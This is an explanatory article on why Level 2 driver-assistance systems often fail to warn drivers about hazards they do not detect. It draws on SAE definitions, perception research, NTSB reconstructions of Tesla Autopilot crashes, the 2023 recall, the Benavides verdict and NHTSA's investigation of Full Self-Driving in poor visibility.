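# When Level 2 driver-assistance systems fail to warn the driver about a road scene they cannot recognise

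## What a Level 2 system is supposed to tell its driver

A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver remains responsible for watching the road and intervening. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) gives Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise as examples. Basic versions combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a gap to the car in front, with lane centring, which steers along the lane markings. More elaborate versions also change lanes, stop at red lights or turn at junctions. Some systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still watch the road.

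A Level 2 system relies on software that works out, from cameras and in many cars radar, where the lane runs and what is in it, and the result is sometimes wrong. A silent failure occurs when the system keeps operating and gives no alert although its picture of the road is wrong or incomplete. A late alert comes too close to the hazard for the driver to respond. A Level 2 system has to tell its driver less than many drivers assume, which helps explain why both happen.

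### Who does what

SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries, defines six levels of driving automation in *J3016* (2021), from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a human could). The level depends on whether the driver or the system steers, controls speed, and detects and responds to objects and events. It also depends on who acts as the fallback when the system breaks down or leaves the conditions it was built for.

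| Task | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System |
| Detecting hazards and responding | Driver, with limited help from the system | System |
| Noticing that the system has reached a limit | Driver | System, which then requests a takeover |
| Fallback | Driver | A person who must be ready to take over on request |

The third row matters most for warnings. At Level 3, the person behind the wheel does not have to supervise. The system must determine whether it is about to leave its permitted conditions, issue a timely request to take over, and keep driving for at least several seconds while the person does so. In SAE International's example of a Level 3 car with a failed radar, the car issues the request, slows down and keeps driving in the meantime. In its example of a Level 1 steering feature with a failed camera, by contrast, the feature switches itself off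 at the same moment as a message appears on the console, and the driver has to steer at once.

SAE International says the driver must supervise a Level 2 system because the system cannot recognise or respond to some events. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the driver's role to the public as "You drive, you monitor."

A driver-assistance system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, for instance motorways in fair weather with good lane markings. Level 2 systems have such a domain too, but SAE International writes that Level 3 and 4 features, unlike those at Levels 1 and 2, monitor and enforce its limits by design. A Level 2 system designed for fair weather can therefore keep steering in fog and still meet the definition of Level 2. Because the levels describe minimum capabilities, a manufacturer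 can build a Level 2 system that checks its own limits and alerts the driver to them, but the definition doesn't require this.

The manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and no one can establish it by testing the car. Two cars could run much the same software on the same road, but only a manufacturer that had declared Level 3 would have committed to giving the driver a takeover request.

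The SAE term "system failure" causes confusion when people argue about crashes. In *J3016* it means a malfunction, and it explicitly excludes temporary lapses at Levels 1 and 2 that come from inherent design limits. If a Level 2 car does not detect a parked trailer because its software was never good enough at recognising them, and the driver gets no alert, that is a silent failure but not a "system failure" under *J3016*.

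### One camera frame, step by step

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) includes a scene from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. A car is parked partly in the lane, and a person is standing at its open boot.

The camera delivers each frame as a grid of colour values. A detector turns the grid into a list of boxes. It is usually a neural network trained on images in which people have drawn boxes around cars, pedestrians and so on. A classifier, in many designs part of the same network, gives each box a label and a score, and the software drops boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker links the remaining boxes from frame to frame into objects with a position, a speed and a history. A planner uses the tracked objects and the lane lines to compute a path and a target speed. A controller converts these into commands for the steering, motor and brakes. The cycle repeats many times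 a second.

In the nuScenes scene the first pass of the software missed the parked car, and the planned action was to keep the speed. For an empty lane that is the correct output. The error happened upstream, and in a chain of this kind the later stages cannot repair it, because they work from the list of objects and not from the image. (Some newer systems train a single network to cover several of these steps. That makes it harder to establish where an object went missing.)

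Trackers reduce the effect of short lapses in detection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car has stopped ahead. The tracker loses an object only after nine missed detections in a row, and by a physics-based calculation, five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, a rate chosen only for illustration, the whole sequence would last 1.4 seconds. An alert triggered by the tracker losing the car would come with only half a second of that sequence left, which would make it nearly useless to a human driver.

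### Three kinds of alert

Drivers hear chimes and see icons, and easily take them all for the same sort of message. They have quite different triggers.

A takeover request tells the driver to take control because the system has reached a limit or is about to. It is triggered by something the system itself detects, such as a fault code, lane lines that the camera can no longer find, or a map position at the end of the approved road. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene" and reserves the term for Level 3. Level 2 cars do show similar messages, but a driver cannot infer from the level that one will come. SAE International gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who should watch both the road and the system's performance and not wait for an alert.

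The driver's behaviour triggers an attention alert. A driver monitoring system uses cameras or steering sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and it issues an alert when hands or gaze have been away too long. UN Regulation 79, the steering rule that covers hands-on systems in many countries outside the US, requires a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an additional acoustic warning after at most 30 seconds. The system must switch off no later than 30 seconds after the acoustic warning starts. *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards body ISO, sets out how attention alerts escalate and describes a typical three-stage sequence for US products on sale in 2025. The system first prompts the driver to look at the road, then to look at the road and put their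 hands on the wheel. In the third stage, the car may brake to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on.

That sequence does not depend on what is happening on the road. A driver who looks ahead with both hands on the wheel will get no attention alert while the car closes on an object that the software has failed to detect. Glancing at a phone on an empty motorway will trigger an alert even when the system is working perfectly.

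A car issues a collision warning when it detects an object outside the car and judges it to be on a collision course. Such warnings belong to what ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the counterpart of *J3016*, calls active safety systems. These identify "perceived" dangers and warn or brake for a moment. They are not part of the levels, so a car at any level may have them. Because the danger must be perceived, an object the car fails to detect cannot set off a warning. ISO/SAE also remark that a driving automation system may share hardware and software with other systems in the vehicle. Where the collision warning relies on the same camera and detector as the lane centring and cruise control, a single missed detection can make both fail at once. Usually only the maker could say how far a given car shares these parts.

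### Why a missed object triggers nothing

A system can warn the driver about a limit only if some component detects that limit. This is routine engineering for a blown fuse or an unplugged camera, but much harder for an object that the detector has missed. Researchers count misses by comparing the detector's output with labels of what was actually in the scene, and a car on the road has no such labels.

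*LFA* (2026), a paper on monitoring object detectors while they run, labels each training image according to whether the detector missed an object that annotators had marked with a box. The procedure pairs each detection with the annotated box of the same class that it overlaps best, provided that the area the two boxes share is at least half of the area they cover together. Any annotated box left unpaired is a miss, or false negative. The image gets the label 1 if it contains a miss and 0 otherwise.

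The label depends on G, which exists in a laboratory because people drew it, but a moving car has only D. A list with no pedestrian on it looks the same whether the road is clear or the detector has overlooked someone. Confidence scores don't help much either, because they belong to boxes, and an overlooked person has no box. *TRIM* (2026), which concerns a detector working from laser scans, notes that the planner receives no explicit indication that a relevant object is missing, and that the detector may otherwise appear to perform reliably. Zimmermann and Holzbach (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, make the same observation about detectors that overlook pedestrians or workers without any warning.

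The system sometimes has partial evidence of a miss. If the detector found the object earlier and then lost it, the tracker still has a record of it, though objects also disappear from view for harmless reasons, such as turning off the road. Some detectors produce weak candidate boxes just below the detection threshold. *TRIM* also notes that perception failures often build up gradually, as an obstruction grows or a sensor degrades, which might give a monitor some evidence before the miss occurs.

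Researchers have also built software that flags out-of-distribution inputs, meaning scenes unlike those the perception software was trained on. Zimmermann and Holzbach point out that recognising an unfamiliar scene is related to, but different from, recognising that an object has been missed. The perception software can handle an unusual street and still miss a pedestrian in an ordinary one.

If a manufacturer does add a component that detects trouble, it must choose how readily that component warns the driver, and it can err in either direction. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, describe this choice for lane keeping assist, a simpler function that nudges a drifting car back and shows on the dashboard whether it has found the lane markings. If the display shows the lane as lost while the camera is finding it well enough, the driver gets a nuisance alert, and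 after enough of those may ignore the display or switch the function off. If the display still reads "detected" after perception has degraded, the driver may go on relying on the system and respond too late. Yang and colleagues consider the second error more damaging, which seems right for any single moment on the road. Over months of driving it is less clear-cut, because the display can't protect drivers who no longer believe it.

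Unwanted braking pushes designers in the same direction. In another scene in *Check Your Blind Spots*, the software brakes hard because it has drawn one oversized box around several distant vehicles. Any threshold that suppresses such phantom objects will sometimes suppress a real one too.

Yang and colleagues point out that production perception systems are proprietary, so outside researchers can record what the car reports about its perception but not the perception itself. Much of the evidence about silent failures is therefore indirect.

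### Four points of failure

An alert can be lost at several points between the camera and the driver, and four are worth distinguishing because each would need a different remedy.

The sensors may be degraded, as when low sun shining through a dirty windscreen washes out the camera image. This case is the easiest to handle, because software can measure the sharp loss of contrast without having to identify what is in the scene. Engineers use the term degradation detection for software that judges whether the car's sensors can still see well enough. The threshold is hard to set because haze thickens into fog gradually.

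In some cases, the system never detects the object or road layout. For example, a pedestrian may step out from behind a parked van and the detector may produce no bounding box, even though the camera is clean and the light is good. Without a detection, nothing triggers a takeover request or a collision warning, and the attention alert will sound only if the driver happens to be looking away.

Sometimes the system detects an object but misclassifies or discards it. SAE International describes a driverless Level 4 car that stops for something apparently too large to drive over, until a remote human assistant looks through its cameras and identifies an empty bag. That mistake delays the car by a few minutes. It is more dangerous for the system to label a solid object in the lane, such as a lost tyre, as a harmless bag or discard it as noise. The software still registered something, so an investigator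 with access to the logs may find it afterwards. Published miss rates can hide the difference between misclassifying an object and failing to detect it. The *LFA* procedure matches bounding boxes only within a class, so it counts a lorry labelled as something else as a missed lorry.

An alert can come too late even when the system recognises the object. Suppose the van in front changes lane and uncovers a stationary queue. The software identifies the queue correctly and sounds a collision warning, but the driver has too little road left to respond. Whether an alert is late depends as much on the driver's reaction time as on the system. ISO cites simulator studies in which drivers took 1 to 3 seconds after a takeover request just to grasp the wheel or touch the brake. At 120 km/h, a car travels 100 metres in three seconds.

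A real event may involve several of these. For example, glare degrades the image, the detector then misses a car, and the system warns the driver only in the last half-second, once the car fills the frame. In such a case, it is generally most useful to ask about the earliest point, when glare degraded the image, because an alert then would have left the driver the most time.

### Who is the safeguard?

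Manufacturers hold that the driver is the safeguard by design, and the standards support them. ISO writes that the Level 2 driver must supervise and be ready to resume driving "whether or not the system issues an alert signal". It says a system may not respond properly because of an object it cannot detect, conditions outside its operational design domain, or a malfunction. Apart from liability, there is a safety argument for this position. If software cannot reliably detect its own misses, a driver who waits for it to report them is in more danger than one who expects no warnings. The driver's eyes are also an independent sensor and can pick out a parked car that the detector has missed. ISO reports that studies of crash records and insurance data have found no effect of Level 2 use on road safety, in either direction, so the accident record is not clear evidence against the arrangement.

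Critics reply that drivers cannot supervise the system well unless it gives them information. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the automated-vehicle safety specialist Phil Koopman accepts that Level 2 automation is not required to warn. He asks how a driver is then supposed to know how faded lane paint can be before the camera loses it, or when haze becomes fog. A system might handle traffic lights stacked vertically but not those mounted sideways, and an ordinary driver would have no reason to suspect it. Koopman argues that the system should enforce limits of this kind, which are a matter of degree, and notify the driver when it reaches them. He adds that reliability makes supervision worse. He doubts that any driver will be ready to brake at the thousandth stop sign after the car has stopped correctly at 999 in a row.

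The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objects to the allocation of responsibility itself. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, its automation expert Frank Mütze (2024) argues that the driver's involvement is now used to justify accepting weaker systems, such as ones that fail to detect an obstacle in the lane. The driver has to make up for the weakness by supervising, which humans do badly over long periods, so the manufacturer installs a camera to supervise the driver. The camera can detect where the driver is looking but not whether the driver is paying attention. Mütze would rather see the effort go into Level 3 systems, which take over responsibility while they drive. The critics get some support from the Department for Transport's review of 59 academic studies, which found that drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities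 and often overestimated how well the systems cope with adverse conditions.

Neither the critics nor the manufacturers believe that current software can detect everything it misses. They disagree about whether watching the road is enough to supervise the system. An attentive driver can see a parked car with its boot open, but not whether the software has detected it. The first sign that it hasn't may be that the driver's own car fails to slow down, by which time part of the available distance has gone. Engineers can plausibly build the warnings critics want for degraded sensors and for conditions outside the operational design domain, because those limits leave measurable traces. Warning about an object that was never detected would require the missing set G, so in that case the manufacturers' insistence that drivers watch the road themselves is much harder to dismiss.

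## Tesla Autopilot crashes without a warning and the 2023 recall

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, used the cars' logs to reconstruct two fatal crashes of Teslas on Autopilot almost second by second. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In neither crash did the car alert the driver to the hazard. Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autopilot in 2023, but the recall concerned drivers who weren't paying attention.

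### Williston, 2016

On the clear afternoon of 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida. A Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) hit the side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off the car's roof and killed its driver. The sun was high and behind the car. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react.

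The car had a forward camera and a radar. The car's log covers 53 variables, including the distance to any vehicle ahead, and contains no sign that the software identified the trailer as a moving or stationary object. The cruise control had detected vehicles ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds. With no object to react to, Autopilot held its speed. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both switched on, but neither activated.

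The NTSB concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". Tesla had built the collision warning to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane. The cruise control could also brake for an object it couldn't classify, but only if both the camera and the radar had detected it. When NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track, neither responded effectively to a car crossing its path. None of the companies NHTSA contacted had designed emergency braking systems for cars up to the 2016 model year to respond to crossing traffic.

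The log doesn't show whether the detector missed the trailer or a later step discarded it. Investigators could not check this from the camera images either, because the images they recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event. The investigators also depended on Tesla's own software to read the data.

All the alerts the driver received were attention alerts. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and chimed after six of those messages. He always responded before the second, louder chime. Above 45 mph, this version of the software waited between one and five minutes before the first message, depending on conditions. His last recorded action was to raise the set speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

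Investigators could not establish what the car driver was doing instead of watching the road. They found no evidence that he was using a phone or laptop, but could not rule it out because his phone and one of his laptops were damaged. The board gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing him to disengage from driving for so long.

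### Mountain View, 2018

The second crash happened on 23 March 2018 on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, where an exit lane splits off to the left. A gore, a long triangle of paved road not meant for driving, separates the exit lane from the main carriageway. It widens towards the end of a concrete barrier, which had a crash cushion in front. A Tesla Model X left its lane, drove up the middle of the gore and hit the cushion. The driver died in hospital.

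The table follows the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), with distances converted to metres.

| Time before impact | Distance to the crash cushion | What the car did | Alert about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | More than 171 m | Followed another car at 64 to 66 mph, about 25 m behind it | None |
| 5.9 seconds | 171 m | Autosteer turned the wheel 5.6 degrees to the left, towards the gore | None |
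| 3.9 seconds | 114 m | No longer detected a car ahead and began accelerating from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 mph | None |
| Impact | 0 m | Hit the cushion at 71 mph | None |

The system had misread the lane and then failed to detect the barrier. The second failure resembles the one at Williston, because Tesla had designed the collision warning to detect vehicles, not crash cushions. NHTSA's tests of such warnings used only vehicle targets and went no faster than 45 mph.

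The lane error is harder to explain. The line on the right of the gore, which marked the edge of the Tesla's proper lane, was worn, and the line on the left was more visible. The sun was bright and slightly to the left of the camera's view, but its effect is uncertain, and people could still see the lines. Tesla's engineers thought Autosteer had probably briefly lost its prediction of the lane, picked up the stronger line on the left, or both.

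Whether the car could have warned the driver depends largely on which of these happened. If Autosteer lost its lane prediction, the car had internal evidence of a problem and could have alerted the driver. If it locked on to the wrong line, it may have been tracking what looked like a valid lane. Autosteer did have a message for inadequate camera or sensor data, which said the function was temporarily unavailable, but no such message appeared in this crash. An alert at the moment the wheel turned would have come 5.9 seconds before impact. Even a driver who took three seconds to grasp the wheel, the slow end of the range that ISO cites, would have had nearly three seconds left to steer or brake.

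The driver was probably playing a game on his phone. The game was the frontmost application, and the phone's data traffic was consistent with online play, though investigators couldn't tell whether he was holding the phone. Earlier in the trip, the car had given him two visual alerts and one audible alert to pay attention. It gave none in the last 15 minutes, even though his hands were off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. On this kind of road, behind another car, the software allowed three minutes with hands off the wheel before the first alert.

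The driver also knew about the problem. The NTSB found two earlier mornings, 27 February and 19 March, when Autosteer had steered left in what appeared to be the same area. Both times the car detected his hands on the wheel, and he corrected the steering within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost taken him into the median "again". Manufacturers can fairly cite those two mornings as evidence that an attentive driver can catch a failure without an alert. But he did not catch the third failure, even though he knew the spot, which is roughly what critics of Level 2 supervision would predict.

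Tesla updated the software that June to demand hands on the wheel immediately if the car detected unusual lane lines, or if it found no valid lane and had no vehicle ahead to follow. This is the closest either case comes to an alert about the scene, because it depends on the road markings and not only on the driver's behaviour, but the software must still detect that something is unusual. At Mountain View, the car was following another vehicle until 3.9 seconds before impact, so the rule about a missing lane would not have applied before then. The NTSB said it was unknown whether the changes would have prevented the crash.

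### What the NTSB asked for

By 2020 the board had investigated two more Autopilot crashes. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, the car ahead of a Tesla changed lanes and revealed a parked fire engine. The Tesla accelerated and hit it at 31 mph. The collision warning sounded only 0.49 seconds before impact, when the Tesla was about seven metres away. In Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019, a Tesla drove under a crossing trailer at 68 mph without any warning, nearly three years after Williston.

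After Williston, the board had made two recommendations to Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 cars. The first was to add safeguards confining each system to its operational design domain. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways with entry and exit ramps, but drivers could switch it on wherever the car detected lane markings, including on the road at Williston, which had junctions and private driveways. The second was to develop better ways to sense whether the driver was engaged. The car measured torque on the steering wheel, which the NTSB called a poor substitute because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The board also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers had installed the safeguards limiting where a system could operate.

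Five of the manufacturers responded by describing steps they were taking to limit where their systems worked. Tesla never formally replied, but it told investigators that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It argued that Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stayed attentive. This position is consistent with the definition of Level 2. The NTSB answered that people are bad at monitoring automation for long periods, so misuse was foreseeable and Tesla's design relied on attention that drivers often wouldn't maintain.

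Tesla shortened the delay before its attention alerts in September 2016 and again after the Mountain View crash. By the time of the 2020 report, a car at 90 mph would show a message after ten seconds, in which it would travel a quarter of a mile (400 metres). The board thought the new timing was still too slow for most crashes.

NHTSA (2018) replied to the Williston recommendations in February 2018. Two years later the board still classed its response on operating limits as unacceptable, and called its approach to automated vehicles "misguided" because the agency essentially waited for problems to occur. In its 2020 report, the board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether Autopilot's limits and foreseeable misuse posed an unreasonable risk, to develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE International, and then to require new Level 2 cars to have monitoring that met them. It also asked the agency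 to test collision warnings against crossing vehicles, roadside safety hardware and other common obstacles.

These measures would have helped in different ways. Confining Autopilot to motorways would have kept it off at Williston and Delray Beach. It would probably not have done so at Mountain View, which was on a motorway, unless the car had also been able to judge that the lane markings were too faded. Better driver monitoring might have helped in all four crashes. Testing against more kinds of obstacle would push manufacturers to detect more of them, and so to warn about more of them. But none of the recommendations asked for a system that would tell the driver when it was unsure what it was looking at.

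### From a preliminary evaluation to a recall query

NHTSA can require a recall if a vehicle has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Its Office of Defects Investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, gathering complaints and crash reports and asking the manufacturer for data. It then closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, which takes longer and includes tests and detailed crash reviews. If the evidence points to a defect, the manufacturer normally agrees to a recall before the agency orders one. The manufacturer must then notify owners and provide a free remedy, which can be an over-the-air software update. If the agency later doubts that the recall covered enough vehicles or that the remedy works, it can open a recall query.

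NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, opened in June 2016 in response to the Williston crash, ended in January 2017 at the first stage, a preliminary evaluation. The NTSB reports that the agency found no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the emergency braking, and no incident in which they had not performed as designed. Checking whether a system performed as designed can't catch a silent failure that comes from a design limit. The car at Williston performed as designed, but its design did not cover lorries crossing the road.

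NHTSA's second investigation began in August 2021, after several Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles or drove into the scenes where they were parked. The agency had examined 16 such crashes by June 2022, when it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. In most of them, forward collision warnings activated immediately before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the crash. Where NHTSA had video, the scene would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds. The typical problem in this group was therefore a late alert, as at Culver City, rather than no alert.

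Tesla filed recall 23V-838 in December 2023. It covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. The filing described the defect as Autosteer controls that might not be prominent or extensive enough to prevent driver misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall.

NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed its engineering analysis in April 2024. Foreseeable misuse had apparently contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard would have been visible for five seconds or more. NHTSA concluded that a "critical safety gap" existed between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

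### What the remedy changed

The software update made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switched Autosteer on and off. It added checks on the driver's attention when Autosteer was used outside controlled-access highways or when the car approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to respond would temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

The remedy concerns attention alerts and the rules for using Autosteer, and it did not make the car report a scene that it had not recognised. The checks outside controlled-access highways depend on the type of road. The checks at traffic lights and stop signs do respond to something ahead, but they work only if the car has identified the light or sign.

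At Williston, the updated software would still have allowed Autosteer on the same road but would have checked the driver more strictly. That might well have made him look up, and he would then have had several seconds to see the lorry. The car would still have had no record of the lorry and given no collision warning. At Mountain View, bigger messages alone would have changed little, because the car displayed none in the 15 minutes before the crash.

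There is still a reasonable case for the remedy. NHTSA's figures suggest that in many crashes the driver could have seen the hazard in good time, and getting drivers to look at the road does not require solving the problem of undetected objects. But the remedy depends entirely on the attention checks, and NHTSA almost immediately doubted that they worked.

The agency opened a recall query on the day it closed the engineering analysis. It cited the results of its own preliminary tests and crashes of cars that had already received the update. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The agency is therefore investigating whether the update keeps drivers engaged. Even if it finds that the update does, that would not establish whether the car can warn drivers about what it has missed.

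More than two years later, the effect of the remedy was still in dispute. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), a Reuters report from September 2026, describes the recall but gives no outcome for the query. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi had written to the transportation secretary about 43 videos that NBC News had found, 17 of them from 2026, which appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards for cases where something blocks the cabin camera or drivers wear sunglasses or hats to defeat it. The videos suggest that some drivers can get past the attention checks, but they don't show how common this is, and they concern both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. NHTSA is examining warnings about the road scene itself in a separate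 investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility.

### The Key Largo verdict

A Miami jury considered the question of warnings in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, went through a junction where the road ended, and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

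The plaintiffs accepted that McGee had been careless. They argued that Tesla shared the blame because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, and promoted it in a way that encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. He was wrong, but a driver could easily come to expect this from a car that brakes for other vehicles every day.

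Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he was responsible for watching the road. It had told drivers this in the manual and on the screen. Tesla also said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. It set compensatory damages at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

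The plaintiffs' claims included defective design and failure to warn. In product liability law, a failure to warn generally concerns what the manufacturer told users about the product's dangers, for example in a manual or on a screen, so whether the car's alerts worked does not settle such a claim. The verdict shows that a jury could hold Tesla partly liable despite its instructions to drivers, but it did not establish that a Level 2 car must alert the driver to an object or junction it has failed to recognise.

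### Two stops on the freeway

In two later cases, the public can't yet tell whether the driver got any alert. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two 2020 Model 3s that stopped in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Seminole County, Florida, and the other in Mesa, Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The reports listed driver assistance as verified to be engaged and the cars' speed as 0 mph.

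Tesla had redacted the crash narrative, the software version and the operating-area field as confidential business information. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, the reports suggest that a Level 2 system was engaged at some point within 30 seconds of impact, which does not establish whether it was still in control when the car stopped.

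The cars may have stopped because their drivers had not responded to attention alerts. At the time of Williston, Autopilot was already programmed to give a final warning in that situation, then slow the car to a halt in its lane and turn on the hazard lights. The software might equally have braked for something that wasn't there, or a fault or the driver might have stopped the car. If unanswered alerts were the reason, the drivers would have had a series of them before the stop; otherwise they may have had none.

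## The US investigation of Tesla Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is separately investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) warns drivers when sun glare, fog or airborne dust impairs its cameras. FSD is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and follows a route on city streets as well as motorways. The agency opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, and upgraded it in March 2026, when it counted nine crashes. The alleged defect is a missing or late alert, though degraded sensors should be the easiest kind of failure to warn about. The Autopilot recall, by contrast, dealt with drivers who weren't paying attention.

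### What degradation detection has to do

In mid-2021 Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage of the case, Tesla then developed a degradation detection system to judge whether the cameras could still see well enough, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. Without radar, a car has no second source of distance measurements when the picture washes out, and it has to detect from the picture itself that the picture has become unreliable.

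Tesla has not published the design of its software for detecting poor visibility. Any such software must first estimate visibility, either from a simple measurement, such as contrast or the share of pixels saturated by bright light, or with a neural network trained on images that people have labelled as showing fog, dust or glare. The estimate can go wrong if the training images include little dust, or if a small patch of glare covers the car ahead while the rest of the frame stays sharp.

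The software must then decide whether visibility is inadequate, and that depends on speed. A car travelling at speed v, whose driver takes t seconds to react and which then brakes at a constant deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v²/2a

At 110 km/h, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 78 metres if it reacts instantly, and in about 139 metres if a driver first takes two seconds to respond to an alert. If haze keeps the cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 100 metres away, the software might be able to brake in time when a driver alerted at that moment could not. An alert about the haze itself could come much earlier, before there is anything to hit, which is the main advantage of degradation detection over a collision warning.

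The decision also needs a threshold. Tesla's figures are not public, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the cameras are impaired in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90 per cent of impaired minutes (its sensitivity) would flag 90 of them. If it also correctly identifies 99 per cent of unimpaired minutes (its specificity), it would raise false alerts in 99 of the other 9,900. More than half of its alerts would then be false. A manufacturer that adjusts the threshold to reduce false alerts will miss more of the impaired minutes.

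Finally, the alert has to reach the driver in time. In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long it keeps driving before it disengages. If recognition and the alert together took three seconds, a car at 110 km/h would travel 92 metres before the driver was alerted.

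### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). Tesla had reported the four crashes under a standing order that requires manufacturers to tell the agency about certain crashes involving driver assistance. In each, the car had entered an area of reduced visibility with FSD engaged. In the fatal crash, a Model Y struck a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023 (The Verge, 2024). One of the other three crashes involved a reported injury.

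Three weeks later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the conditions under investigation as those the car "cannot clear". This excludes ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can deal with. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the more thorough stage of a defect investigation. Its opening summary for that stage (2026) covers a larger fleet and a narrower question.

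| | October and November 2024 | March to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 4 | 9, with 6 recent incidents still to analyse |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | FSD fails to detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility | Degradation detection fails to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately |
| FSD must have been engaged | Within 30 seconds before the crash | Within 15 seconds before the crash |

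The new wording of the defect matters more than the larger numbers. In 2024, a car that slowed down in fog without alerting the driver might have satisfied NHTSA. By 2026, the agency was asking specifically whether the software detected its own degraded state and alerted the driver. A car can meet the definition of Level 2, which requires no such alert, and still be defective under US law.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD "did not detect common roadway conditions that impaired its visibility and/or provide alerts" until immediately before the crash. The agency has not published how many of the nine crashes involved no alert and how many involved a late one. It also has not published the cars' speeds or the timing of the alerts, so outsiders cannot reconstruct these crashes as the NTSB reconstructed the Mountain View crash.

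NHTSA may well have those details. In 2024 it asked Tesla for the speed at impact, the interval between the last visibility alert and the crash, and the number of alerts of each type. One type was "Non-Driver Facing", which would cover cases where the car detected poor visibility but showed the driver nothing. That would be a different fault from failing to detect the fog, and probably easier to fix.

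Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA writes that in each of them FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". If FSD lost track of a car in the glare, its tracker had a record of that car, and the car's disappearance, combined with a washed-out image, would have been a good reason to alert the driver. If FSD never detected the car, only the visibility estimate could have triggered an alert.

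### Couldn't the driver see the fog?

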